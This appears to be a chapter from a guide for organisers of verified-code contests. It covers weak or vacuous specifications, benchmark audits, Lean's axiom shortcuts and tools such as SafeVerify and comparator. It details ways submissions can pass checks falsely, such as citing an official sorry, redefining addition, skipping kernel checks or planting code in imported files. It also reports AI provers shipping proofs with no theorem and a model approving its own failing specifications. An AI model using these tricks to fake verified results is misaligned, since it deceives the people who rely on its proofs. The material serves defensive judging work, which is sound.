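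## Writing specifications for programs that must be proved correct

In a verified-code contest, contestants choose both the program and the proof. The easiest program to verify is often one that does almost nothing, and only the specification can rule it out.

### A specification for sorting

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the example below, `Sorted` means that no number in a list is larger than a later one, and the body of `Insert` is omitted.

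```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
{
  r := [];
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant Sorted(r)
  { r := Insert(a[i], r); }
}

method Insert(x: int, s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(t)
```

`Sort` starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers from `a` one at a time. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which describe the output. The `requires` line is a precondition, so whoever calls `Insert` must pass it a sorted list, and `Insert` may rely on that. The `invariant` line is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every round. Dafny needs it because it can't try the loop on every possible list. Instead it checks that the empty list is sorted and that every round that starts with a sorted list also ends with one.

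In a contest, the organiser sets the pre- and postconditions of `Sort`, and the contestant writes the rest, including the invariants. A bad invariant only makes the contestant's own proof fail, but a bad postcondition lets wrong programs win. The postcondition above lets a contestant delete the whole loop and keep `r := []`, because an empty list is sorted.

The usual repair is to require the output to be a permutation of the input:

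```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

Every number must now occur exactly as often in `r` as in `a`. Requiring only the same length would still allow a list of zeros, and requiring only the same set of values would allow a program to drop repeats. To meet the new requirement, the proof of the intended program needs a second invariant, that `r` contains exactly the first `i` numbers of `a`.

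A program that loops forever satisfies both postconditions if they only have to hold when the program finishes. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program always finishes. The table shows which bad programs each version of the specification allows.

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | Sorted | Sorted permutation | Sorted permutation, must finish |
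|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | [3, 1, 3] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Sorts downwards | [3, 3, 1] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Returns an empty list | [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Sorts and drops repeats | [1, 3] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Loops for ever | none | accepted | accepted | rejected |

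Dafny normally requires a proof of termination, but not every verifier does. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses Velvet, a Lean-based verifier that supports correctness proofs with or without termination, so an organiser has to choose which to require.

Proving termination can also be the hardest part of a task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, and found one that depended on the Collatz conjecture, then open. The Collatz sequence halves n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. A program that follows the sequence until it reaches 1 finishes on every positive input only if the conjecture is true.

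### Weak, impossible and leaky specifications

An empty list can also satisfy specifications that experts have approved. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny task to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote the specification, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no repeats, and an empty list meets both conditions. Requiring every shared element to appear in the result fixes this, but still allows the elements to come in any order. That is probably fine for this task, but the organiser should decide it deliberately.

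Specifications of real systems have the same weakness. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the broken system still passed verification.

A faulty precondition is easier to overlook because the postcondition can still be perfect. If `Sort` had the precondition `|a| <= 1`, a contestant could return the input unchanged, because a list with at most one number is already sorted. If the precondition required `a` to be strictly increasing and also to contain some number twice, no list would satisfy it, so every program would meet the specification. Silva and colleagues call such a specification vacuous, like the vacuous theorems of the previous section.

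A specification is infeasible if some valid input has no acceptable output, which means that no program can pass. Sosso and colleagues found a common cause in CLEVER, where 15 specifications said "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element" is false for an empty list, whatever the program returns.

Some specifications contain a program that satisfies them. If the postcondition of `Sort` were `r == MergeSort(a)`, with `MergeSort` defined in the challenge file, a contestant could copy the definition. *CLEVER* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, therefore favors specifications that Lean can't evaluate by computation alone.

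### How to test a specification

The organiser should first check that some input satisfies the precondition, because otherwise every later test of the program is meaningless. Silva and colleagues add the line `assert false` at the end of their test code and run Dafny again. If Dafny proves the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other. If it doesn't, they may still be contradictory, so the organiser needs a concrete valid input, as with theorem statements.

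Next come known right and wrong cases. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, sort them into four kinds and illustrate them with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0:

- The precondition should accept the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A specification that demands a strictly increasing array fails here.
- It should reject [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted.
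- The postcondition should accept -1 as the answer when the number is 24, which isn't in the array.
- It should reject position 3 for the number 20. There is a 20 at that position, but the leftmost one is at position 1.

The organiser should also verify a known good program, then break it on purpose and check whether the broken versions still verify. In the sorting example, "sorted" alone rejects two of the six bad programs, while the full specification rejects all six. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, automated this check for Dafny with 40 kinds of small change, such as swapping an operator or deleting a statement. The tool records which of the changed programs, called mutants, survive by still verifying. They ran it on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications.

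The share of rejected mutants is only a rough score. Some mutants survive because the change does not affect what the program does. Others fail only because the old invariants no longer fit the changed loop, so their rejection is not evidence about the postcondition.

Silva and colleagues remove the first ambiguity by running the original and each surviving mutant on the same inputs. If both verify but their outputs differ, the specification allows at least two answers. For example, one method counts the extra rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0. Given a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies, although this specification was labelled strong in the benchmark.

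Their tool can also prove that a specification allows only one answer. It calls the method twice on the same input, and Dafny has to prove that the outputs are equal using only the pre- and postconditions. This is possible for the full sorting specification, since two sorted lists with the same numbers must be identical, but not if the postcondition is only `Sorted(r)`. A specification can pass this test and still require the wrong answer, such as a list in descending order when the task asks for ascending. Many good tasks also have several right answers, so an organiser shouldn't treat every specification that Silva and colleagues call weak as a mistake.

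An organiser without a reference program can test the specification on altered outputs. Feng and colleagues take an input with its correct output, then replace the output with random values and with small variations, such as a flipped Boolean or a list with one element deleted. If the task has only one right answer and the postcondition accepts an altered output, the postcondition is too weak. In one example, the program must decide whether an array is a rotated sorted array. The draft postcondition required only that the array have this property if the result is true, so a program that always returns false would pass.

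Such testing took nine minutes to find 13 faults in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks, whereas checking equivalence with an AI prover took about eight hours. But the tests can miss a condition that is too strict only in rare cases. Feng and colleagues' system wrote three such specifications, and its tests caught none of them.

The test harness, the code that runs the tests, can be faulty too. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 469 recorded failures of AI-written specifications on VERINA tasks and found that 357 carried errors from the harness. The other 112 lacked enough evidence to confirm a real fault. Before anyone blames a specification, they should check that the harness passes one known to be good.

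### What benchmarks of verified code have found

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the collection of 12,504 specifications mentioned earlier. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having an AI write verified code from a formal specification. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models tested solved it, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The Lean figure excludes a separate group of 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 42%.

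The researchers then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had solved a different task from the intended one. The researchers rightly don't count this as cheating, because a model that returns a trivial program for a trivial specification has done what the organiser's file required.

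*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) was prepared more carefully. At least two people reviewed each task, and the tests included wrong cases as well as right ones. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model of the time, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs on its first try. Feng and colleagues still found 16 faulty specifications in the benchmark, using random testing and an AI prover. Ye, Yan and colleagues have acknowledged and addressed 15 of them.

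CLEVER did much worse. Random testing flagged 18 of its 161 entries. Sosso and colleagues then had three AI agents audit every task and found errors in the reference specifications of 80. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Random testing had missed most of these errors, much as automatic checkers did with ProofNet's theorem statements.

A successful proof doesn't show that the specification is sound. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct for 34 of the CLEVER entries with flawed specifications. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Comparing each specification with a separately written one exposed more.

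Human labels are also unreliable. Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 Dafny methods from two benchmarks and disagreed with the original label for 16.3% of them. In the benchmark that people labeled by hand, 19 of the 20 disagreements were over specifications that had been labeled strong but allowed more than one answer.

As with miniF2F, repairs to the benchmark make published scores hard to compare. *WybeCoder* (2026) translated the CLEVER tasks for another verifier and repaired the impossible specifications it identified, so its results are not strictly comparable with those on the original tasks.

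### When contestants write the specification

A contestant who writes both the specification and the program can write a specification that every program satisfies, then prove the program correct against it. Ye and colleagues therefore require contestants to prove that the program meets the organiser's specification, even in the part of VERINA where contestants also write their own.

CLEVER goes further and requires a proof that the contestant's specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. This strict test depends on the reference being right and the problem having only one reasonable reading. Across its runs, Claude wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. Besides the faulty references, 13 tasks had another defensible reading, often because the text didn't specify what should happen at the edge of the permitted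 inputs.

The equivalence test also has a loophole. It requires a proof that exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. Suppose the reference accidentally requires the output for an empty list to be both 0 and 1, and the contestant's version requires it to be both 5 and 6. No program satisfies either specification, so the two are equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing the specifications separately for each input and output, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

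If the audit instead counts programs proved against the agent's own specification, Claude succeeds on 96.2% of the tasks whose fixed parts have no defects. Under CLEVER's rule, its best result is 59 of 161. The higher figure is probably closer to what the agent can do, but it depends on the agents judging which specifications are valid, with the researchers inspecting the results. A contest with prizes can't let contestants judge their own specifications this way.

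Hidden tests are a workable compromise. Agarwal and colleagues set 581 tasks from the programming site Codeforces, where competitors try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, and reused those inputs to test specifications written for Verus. When they tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the tasks. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs reduced this to 58%. When the same model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test.

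### Proofs about a model of the program

A contestant may prove a theorem about a simplified model when the organiser cares about a real program. Suppose the real program finds the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. This always works in a model with unlimited integers, but on a machine with fixed-size integers the sum can exceed the largest possible value and become negative. Verus requires programmers to handle this overflow, and Bursuc and colleagues give that as one reason why language models did worse in Verus than in Dafny. Some of Dafny's higher score may therefore come from its use of unlimited integers.

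Decimal numbers cause similar trouble because computers round them. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used testing library, argues that proofs about neural networks are irrelevant if they treat the rounded numbers as exact.

Translating a program into a proof language adds another gap, between the translated version and the original. *FVSpec* (2026) turned 2,623 tests from real Python projects into 9,415 Lean challenges, with a median score of 0.65 for how faithfully the challenges preserve the originals' structure. They can still be good proof problems, but a solution is a theorem about the Lean version, and nobody should advertise it as a guarantee for the Python code. An organiser who wants that guarantee has to check that the two versions behave the same way, at the very least by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

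### The lean-zip case

One way to avoid a translated model is to write the program itself in Lean. AI agents did this for lean-zip, the compression library from the first section, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Lean (2026) presented this as a case in which an AI "proved the code correct".

Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a program verified in Lean, and published the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me. Gopinathan asked a Claude agent to look for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

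One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The declared size of the data in a 156-byte file can be several exabytes. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program checks the declared size first. Nobody had specified how the archive reader should behave or proved any theorems about it.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs as they run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and could then write far more data than they could hold. A crafted ZIP file or a five-line Lean program unrelated to lean-zip could trigger the bug.

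Neither bug refutes a proof. The theorem about compression and decompression is still true, and Gopinathan says that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. The post's title suggests something worse than what happened. Still, a crash on a malicious file is just as bad for the user whether or not the faulty module was verified, and "proved the code correct" is a much broader claim than the theorem supports.

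In a contest that required only that theorem, lean-zip would deserve to win. But if the contest required a safe program for opening ZIP files, its specification should have covered the archive reader, including how it handles false sizes. Even then, a specification of lean-zip couldn't have fixed the bug in the runtime. To find that kind of bug, an organiser has to run the compiled program on hostile inputs, as Gopinathan did.

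## Deciding which axioms and shortcuts a proof may use

Every proof assistant has features that let a user mark something as proved without the usual check. Honest users need them, for example to finish a main argument before proving its lemmas or to settle a computation that would take the kernel weeks. A contest organiser has to decide which of these features a winning entry may use, and needs a reliable way to detect the others.

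### The escape hatches

Lean's best-known shortcut is `sorry`, which closes any goal without a proof. Lean turns it into a built-in axiom called `sorryAx`, and does the same when a proof fails with an error, so what the missing part was supposed to prove remains unchecked. The `axiom` command adds a new assumption, and the kernel checks only that it is well-formed. Native evaluation settles a goal by running compiled code, and the kernel doesn't repeat the computation. The `debug.skipKernelTC` option stores a proof without sending it to the kernel.

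Other systems have close equivalents:

| System | Leaves a proof unfinished | Adds an assumption | Skips a check or trusts outside code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Axiom` | `Unset Guard Checking`, `native_compute` |
| Isabelle | `sorry` | `axiomatization` | oracles, including the `eval` method |
| Dafny | a lemma without a body | `assume` | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` |
| Verus | `admit()` | `assume(...)` | `external_body` |
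| ACL2 | `skip-proofs` | `defaxiom` | trust tags (`defttag`) |

Rocq's guard check makes sure that recursive functions finish, because a "proof" that keeps calling itself could establish anything. An Isabelle oracle is a procedure whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them from its rules. In Verus, `external_body` makes the verifier assume a function's specification without checking its code. ACL2's trust tags are the most permissive, because a file that declares one can then run Lisp code that changes ACL2 itself, even making it accept 1 + 1 = 3.

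Rocq's `Print Assumptions` and Isabelle's `thm_oracles` trace what a finished theorem depends on, though `thm_oracles` covers only oracles, not added axioms. By default, ACL2 won't certify a file that uses any of its three features for bypassing proof. Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver and produce no proof term to inspect, so the organiser has to look for shortcuts in the program text. The command `dafny audit` automates this search for Dafny.

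### Lean's three standard axioms

Slightly simplified, the axioms that Lean users normally take for granted are:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

The axiom `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when they are merged into a new type, called a quotient. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), for example, both represent the fraction one half, and this axiom makes them equal in the merged type. `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type known to have one, without indicating which. According to the course notes of Lean Forward, a Dutch research project, quotients are used to construct the real numbers, and choice implies that every proposition is either true or false.

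Mathlib uses all three throughout, so a contest that banned them would rule out most ordinary mathematics. Allowing them also carries very little risk. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's logic with these axioms is consistent if standard set theory, extended with some very large infinite sets, is consistent. Codewars' *Lean*, a rules page on a site for programming exercises, allows classical principles such as choice "without reservation". Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* describes a contest to make a compiler's output more efficient while a fixed correctness theorem still holds. The report it displays for that theorem lists exactly these three axioms.

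Axioms can cause problems when the contestant has to supply a program. According to Lean's textbook, axioms affect what a definition can compute, and the axiom of choice supplies an object without a method for finding it. Niels Voss gives an example in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened. The task is to write a program that takes n and returns a prime larger than n. A contestant can prove that such a function exists without computing anything, then use Lean's keyword `partial` to define a program of the required type that loops forever. SafeVerify, a checking tool documented on Lean's package registry Reservoir, therefore rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`.

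### Reading an axiom report

The command `#print axioms toy` lists every axiom behind the theorem `toy`. Lean starts from the finished proof term, follows each theorem and definition it refers to, and collects the axioms it reaches. For the toy theorem from the first section, the list is empty. Other reports could look like this:

```
'A' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
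'B' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
'C' depends on axioms: [propext, C._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
'D' depends on axioms: [D_is_true]
```

Theorem A is fine. Theorem B has a gap, either in its own proof or in something it cites. Theorem C relies on native evaluation, and Theorem D relies on an axiom that somebody added. The gap in B might be invisible in the editor, because Lean shows a check mark beside a theorem even if a lemma it uses contains `sorry`.

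A statement can have a clean `#print axioms` report and still not mean what it should, since a contestant may have redefined the + sign. The proof may also be invalid. The command looks for axioms in a term without checking the term, so a clean report is possible for an invalid proof that skipped the kernel check through `debug.skipKernelTC`. The organiser has to run the stored proof through the kernel again to catch this. The contestant's code can also change how the command behaves if both run in the same Lean session.

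Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms has had bugs. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) derived a contradiction from a compiled computation that used random input and gave two different answers, yet the command listed no axioms. A later bug, described in the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, left out axioms mentioned only by other axioms, so native evaluation could again go unlisted. Another, in version 4.19, could hide axioms after an earlier error. Lean's developers have fixed the two later bugs, and the random-input trick depended on a mechanism that Lean no longer has. In Rute's discussion, Carneiro judged the command's underlying code correct as long as the kernel would accept everything that code reads. The organiser should therefore collect the axioms outside the contestant's session and reject any proof that fails a fresh kernel check.

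### Citing the organiser's own `sorry`

A challenge file with `sorry` in place of the proofs has an awkward property. To Lean, an official statement that ends in `sorry` is a theorem like any other, so a contestant who imports the file can cite it:

```
theorem my_solution (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) :
    a ∧ b ∧ a := toy a b ha hb
```

This submission doesn't contain the word `sorry`, and Lean gives no warning for it, because the `sorry` is in the organiser's file and Lean issues the warning there. Only the axiom report shows that the proof relies on `sorry`, by listing `sorryAx`. Carneiro objected to `sorry` in official statements for this reason.

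The command `proof_wanted`, from Batteries, a library that extends Lean's standard one, states a theorem without making it available. In an older version of Batteries, Lean checked that the statement was well-formed and then discarded it, so nothing could cite it. The current version keeps a private placeholder which records that somebody wants a proof, but a contestant still can't use it to close a goal. Other "wanted" statements can refer to the placeholder, but only as an explicit assumption.

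This suits a library of open problems that contestants will import. For judging, `sorry` is still the practical choice, because Lean's comparator needs an ordinary theorem in the challenge file to compare with the contestant's. The trick doesn't work there, because comparator rejects any solution that depends on `sorryAx`.

Some projects deliberately leave lemmas unproved and want proofs that rely only on those lemmas. An axiom report can't enforce this if the lemmas end in `sorry`, because every gap appears under the same name. Declaring each open lemma as a named axiom solves the problem, because the report then lists the ones a proof uses. But contestants can also cite an axiom left in a problem file by mistake, so the 199 axioms in ProverBench's problem files are serious faults.

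### Native evaluation

Lean can prove some statements, such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5, by calculation. The tactic `decide` runs a procedure that returns true or false, and the kernel works through the calculation itself, which becomes very slow when there are millions of cases. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. `bv_decide` proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers by calling a SAT solver and checking the solver's certificate with compiled code. Users have to trust the compiled code that checks the certificate, but not the SAT solver.

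That code depends on much more than the kernel. It passes through Lean's compiler, which is far more complicated than the kernel, and then through a C compiler. Voss recalls a case where the C compiler removed an infinite loop, which left the program's behaviour undefined.

Replaced functions are a bigger problem. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another number, and addition counts upwards one step at a time. Compiled programs would be too slow if they worked this way, so they use fast arithmetic routines. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` make such replacements, and Lean does not require a proof that the new function gives the same results as the old one. Voss estimates that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements and thinks it very unlikely that all are correct.

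Contestants can also add their own replacements, so accepting native evaluation means trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions, as Carneiro (2025) points out in *ofReduceBool and all that*. Carneiro calls the axiom that marked its use "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" unless one only checks that it is absent. Lean's manual describes tactics like `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy because the additional code is fixed and vetted. Both views are reasonable, but Carneiro's concern applies when an organiser lets contestants choose what to compile.

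Lean has changed how it reports all this. Up to version 4.28, the kernel called the compiled code while it checked the proof, and relied on a general axiom that such results are correct. Since version 4.29, released in March 2026, the tactic runs the computation first and then adds an axiom for that one result. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, shows the reports for one theorem before and after the change:

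```
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
         Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
         bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) summarizes the new rule as one axiom per native computation. Version 4.35 removed the old `trustCompiler` machinery.

The new reports are more useful because a reader can see how many results a proof takes on trust and jump from each axiom to the tactic that added it. Independent checkers could not handle such proofs before, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. They should now be able to take the listed results as assumptions and check everything else, though it is still as hard as before to know whether those results are true.

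The change can also break an old judge without anyone noticing. A script that rejects `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` but allows everything else will accept every native proof from version 4.29 on, because neither name appears in the report any more. A script that allows only the three standard axioms needs no update. The organiser can't safely allow axioms just because their names contain `_native`, since a contestant could name their own axiom that way.

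Banning native evaluation has little effect on honest contestants, at least on competition problems. When Yang and colleagues audited 197 proofs that Kimina-Prover-72B had produced for miniF2F, 186 passed a strict axiom policy, and the other 11 all used `native_decide`.

### The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a mismatch between the logical definition of a low-level Lean function and the compiled code that replaces it. Its researchers found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The function extracts part of a string. If the requested part starts at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

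Lean's ordinary evaluation and native evaluation used different versions of a string function, which gave different answers for a position outside the string. Each answer could be turned into a theorem, and together the two theorems imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks. No check compared the two versions of the function for positions outside the string.

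The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and another fix five days after the report made the two versions agree. The kernel had worked correctly throughout. Even before the fixes, a contest that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof, because its axiom report had a fourth entry, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. One that allowed native evaluation would have had no defence until somebody found the bug. Nobody knows how many of the other replacements have similar bugs.

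### The `apply?` fault

The three faulty proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 never became theorems, so they used no forbidden axiom. Two were solutions to PutnamBench problems by the smaller, 7B version of the model, and one was for miniF2F. All used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a result that fits the goal. When it can't finish the proof, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, which Lean should then warn about.

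*apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) explains why no warning appeared in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. Lean puts a special kind of `sorry` where it has already reported an error, and hides later messages that contain this marker so that one mistake doesn't fill the screen with errors. But `apply?` inserted the marker without reporting an error first. The proofs also contained a mistake in universe levels, which are the sizes Lean assigns to types to avoid paradoxes. Lean detected this mistake but hid the message because it contained the marker. The mistake also made Lean stop just before the step that would have both added the theorem to the environment, Lean's record of everything declared so far, and produced the warning about `sorry`.

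In one of the Putnam problems, an n by n matrix has only 1 and -1 as entries, and its rows are mutually orthogonal. The contestant has to show that an a by b block of 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. The prover converted both sides of this inequality to cardinal numbers, Lean's type for the sizes of sets, and back again, which caused the universe mistake. It left the inequality itself, which was all it had to prove, to `apply?`. The file compiled without errors or warnings but contained no theorem.

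Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classified the fault as a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Rute (2025) notes in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that neither building the project nor running lean4checker, both standard checks, would have caught it. lean4checker passes stored proofs through the kernel again, and here it had none to recheck. `#print axioms` would have caught the fault because it gives an error when the theorem doesn't exist, even though it wouldn't have reported `sorryAx`.

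The fault behind the DeepSeek proofs disappeared in Lean 4.13.0, when the order of Lean's checks changed. DeepSeek would have avoided the false claims by using a Lean version that was already available. While investigating this fault, Zhu found a similar one that still existed in May 2025, which the developers fixed for 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues combine the two faults and date the fix to 4.20.0.

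According to the same audit, comparator does not address the `apply?` bug because the bug "operated below the tactic layer". This is probably wrong about whether comparator would accept the proofs. According to Lean's documentation, comparator exports the contestant's compiled file, looks for each theorem named in the organiser's settings, and compares its statement with the official one. If the theorem is missing, comparator has nothing to compare and should reject the submission, whether or not Lean displayed a warning.

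Nobody appears to have published a run of comparator on these proofs, but Rob Lewis's autograder for students' Lean homework is a close substitute, since it also compares a submission with a reference file. Morrison ran it on a minimal example of the fault in Lean 4.9.0, and it reported that the declaration was not in the submission. The remark is fair in a narrower sense, because comparator can't repair a prover whose developers rewarded it for such files during training. To prevent that, the developers would need an equally strict check in the training loop.

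### Banning words or inspecting the proof

Many organisers search submissions for words like `sorry` and `native_decide`. The search is quick and gives contestants a clear error message, but it is a weak defence. `sorry` has synonyms, including `admit`, and Rute mentions AI developers who were surprised to discover this. Searching for `sorry` also misses a proof that cites the organiser's unfinished theorem, or one that ends in `apply?`. A metaprogram can assemble a forbidden name from harmless pieces. A word ban can also reject a valid proof because a comment contains a banned word.

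Mathlib's maintainers had a similar debate when Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed an automatic warning against the tactic. Damiano Testa asked whether the warning should instead look for the axiom that the tactic introduces, since the axiom is the danger. For a contest, Testa's approach is better, because a proof that depends on an axiom must refer to it somewhere, however the contestant wrote the source.

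Searching the source text is still useful for finding keywords that are hard to detect in compiled files. The SafeVerify documentation on Reservoir puts `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable` in this group and suggests scanning for them. They do no harm in a pure proof contest without native evaluation, because the kernel ignores replacements. They matter when the judge will run the contestant's program, since that program may not be the one in the theorem.

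For a Lean contest with prizes, a sensible policy would be:

| Shortcut | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Allowed | Ordinary mathematics needs them, and the risk is very small |
| `decide` without native evaluation | Allowed | The kernel does the calculation itself |
| `apply?` and other search tactics | Allowed | A successful search leaves an ordinary proof, and the judge can detect a failed one |
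| Named axioms supplied by the organiser | Allowed with disclosure | The result holds only if these assumptions are true |
| `bv_decide` | Allowed with disclosure, if the problems need it | The compiled code is fixed and vetted, but someone has to read each axiom it adds |
| `native_decide` | Forbidden | It trusts the compiler and every replaced function, including the contestant's |
| Axioms added by the contestant | Forbidden | A contestant could assume the answer |
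| `sorry`, including a cited official `sorry` | Forbidden | Part of the proof is missing |
| `debug.skipKernelTC` | Forbidden | The kernel never sees the proof |
| `implemented_by`, `extern`, `partial` and `unsafe` in a submitted program | Forbidden if the judge runs the program | The program may behave differently from the one in the theorem, or never finish |

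## Isolating the submission and comparing it with the official statement

Building a Lean file runs code written by its author. Tactics and metaprograms are programs that can read and write files, so a submission can do anything on the judge's machine that the judge's account can do. In the discussion of Lean checkers that Rute opened, Niels Voss pointed out that a file could contain a virus that permanently makes the installed copy of Lean accept certain proofs, perhaps disguised as a repair to the installation. Carneiro added that a file can contain code that runs as soon as another file imports it. Opening a submission in the Lean editor also runs its code, so a referee can inspect a suspicious entry more safely by reading it as plain text or using a disposable machine.

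A dishonest contestant can also change what the theorem statement means, which is much easier than attacking the machine and takes no hacking skill.

### A proof that 1 + 0 = 0

Rute gives an example that is only two lines long:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

When Lean elaborates `1 + 0`, it looks up which operation is registered as addition for the natural numbers. The first line registers multiplication as addition, and Lean uses this newer entry instead of the standard one. The kernel therefore receives the claim that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, and the tactic `rfl` proves it by calculation.

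Lean is working correctly here. The file builds without errors, and neither lean4checker nor the axiom report shows a problem. Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0` because it prints the usual symbol for whatever is registered as addition. In a submission of several thousand lines, the redefinition could be anywhere above the theorem. To catch it reliably, the judge has to compare what each symbol refers to in the submission with what it refers to in the official file.

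### Check marks, lean4checker and SafeVerify

The check marks in Lean's editor are the weakest defence. They show that the kernel accepted a proof of the statement with the meaning it has in that file. This catches unfinished proofs and unintentional bugs in tactics.

lean4checker works on the compiled files, whose names end in `.olean`, where Lean stores the results of a build. Rechecking the stored proofs catches a metaprogram that has added a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. With the option `--fresh` it rechecks the imported files too. Since version 4.28, according to the Lean Language Reference, the tool comes with Lean under the name `leanchecker`. But it has no information about which theorem the organiser wanted, which is why it would have missed the `apply?` fault.

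SafeVerify, by a Lean user called GasStationManager, adds the missing comparison. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled files, the organiser's target with its `sorry` placeholders and the contestant's submission, and replays both through the kernel. Every theorem in the target must appear in the submission with the same name and statement, and its proof may use only the three standard axioms. The proof of 1 + 0 = 0 fails because its statement uses a different addition operation from the target's.

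Definitions must match as well, except for unfinished ones, which the contestant may complete. SafeVerify also lets the contestant rewrite a complete function g in the target if g calls an unfinished function f. To avoid this, Reservoir suggests making g take a function as an input instead of calling f directly.

SafeVerify doesn't check imported files. Carneiro noticed that a contestant could put malformed declarations in a second file and import it. GasStationManager replied that this didn't matter on a website that accepted only single-file submissions. That is true, but many large proofs have more than one file. SafeVerify also needs compiled files as input, and compiling a submission runs the contestant's code. The documentation recommends doing this in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can reach only certain files and services.

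Comparator runs the build itself in a sandbox and doesn't trust the contestant's other files. The table shows how the four checks should handle different submissions.

| Submission | Editor or build | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a theorem without a kernel check | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Redefines + to prove 1 + 0 = 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
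| Compiles but contains no theorem, as in the `apply?` fault | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Uses the malformed number of January 2026, described below | accepts | accepts | accepted until a fix | rejects |
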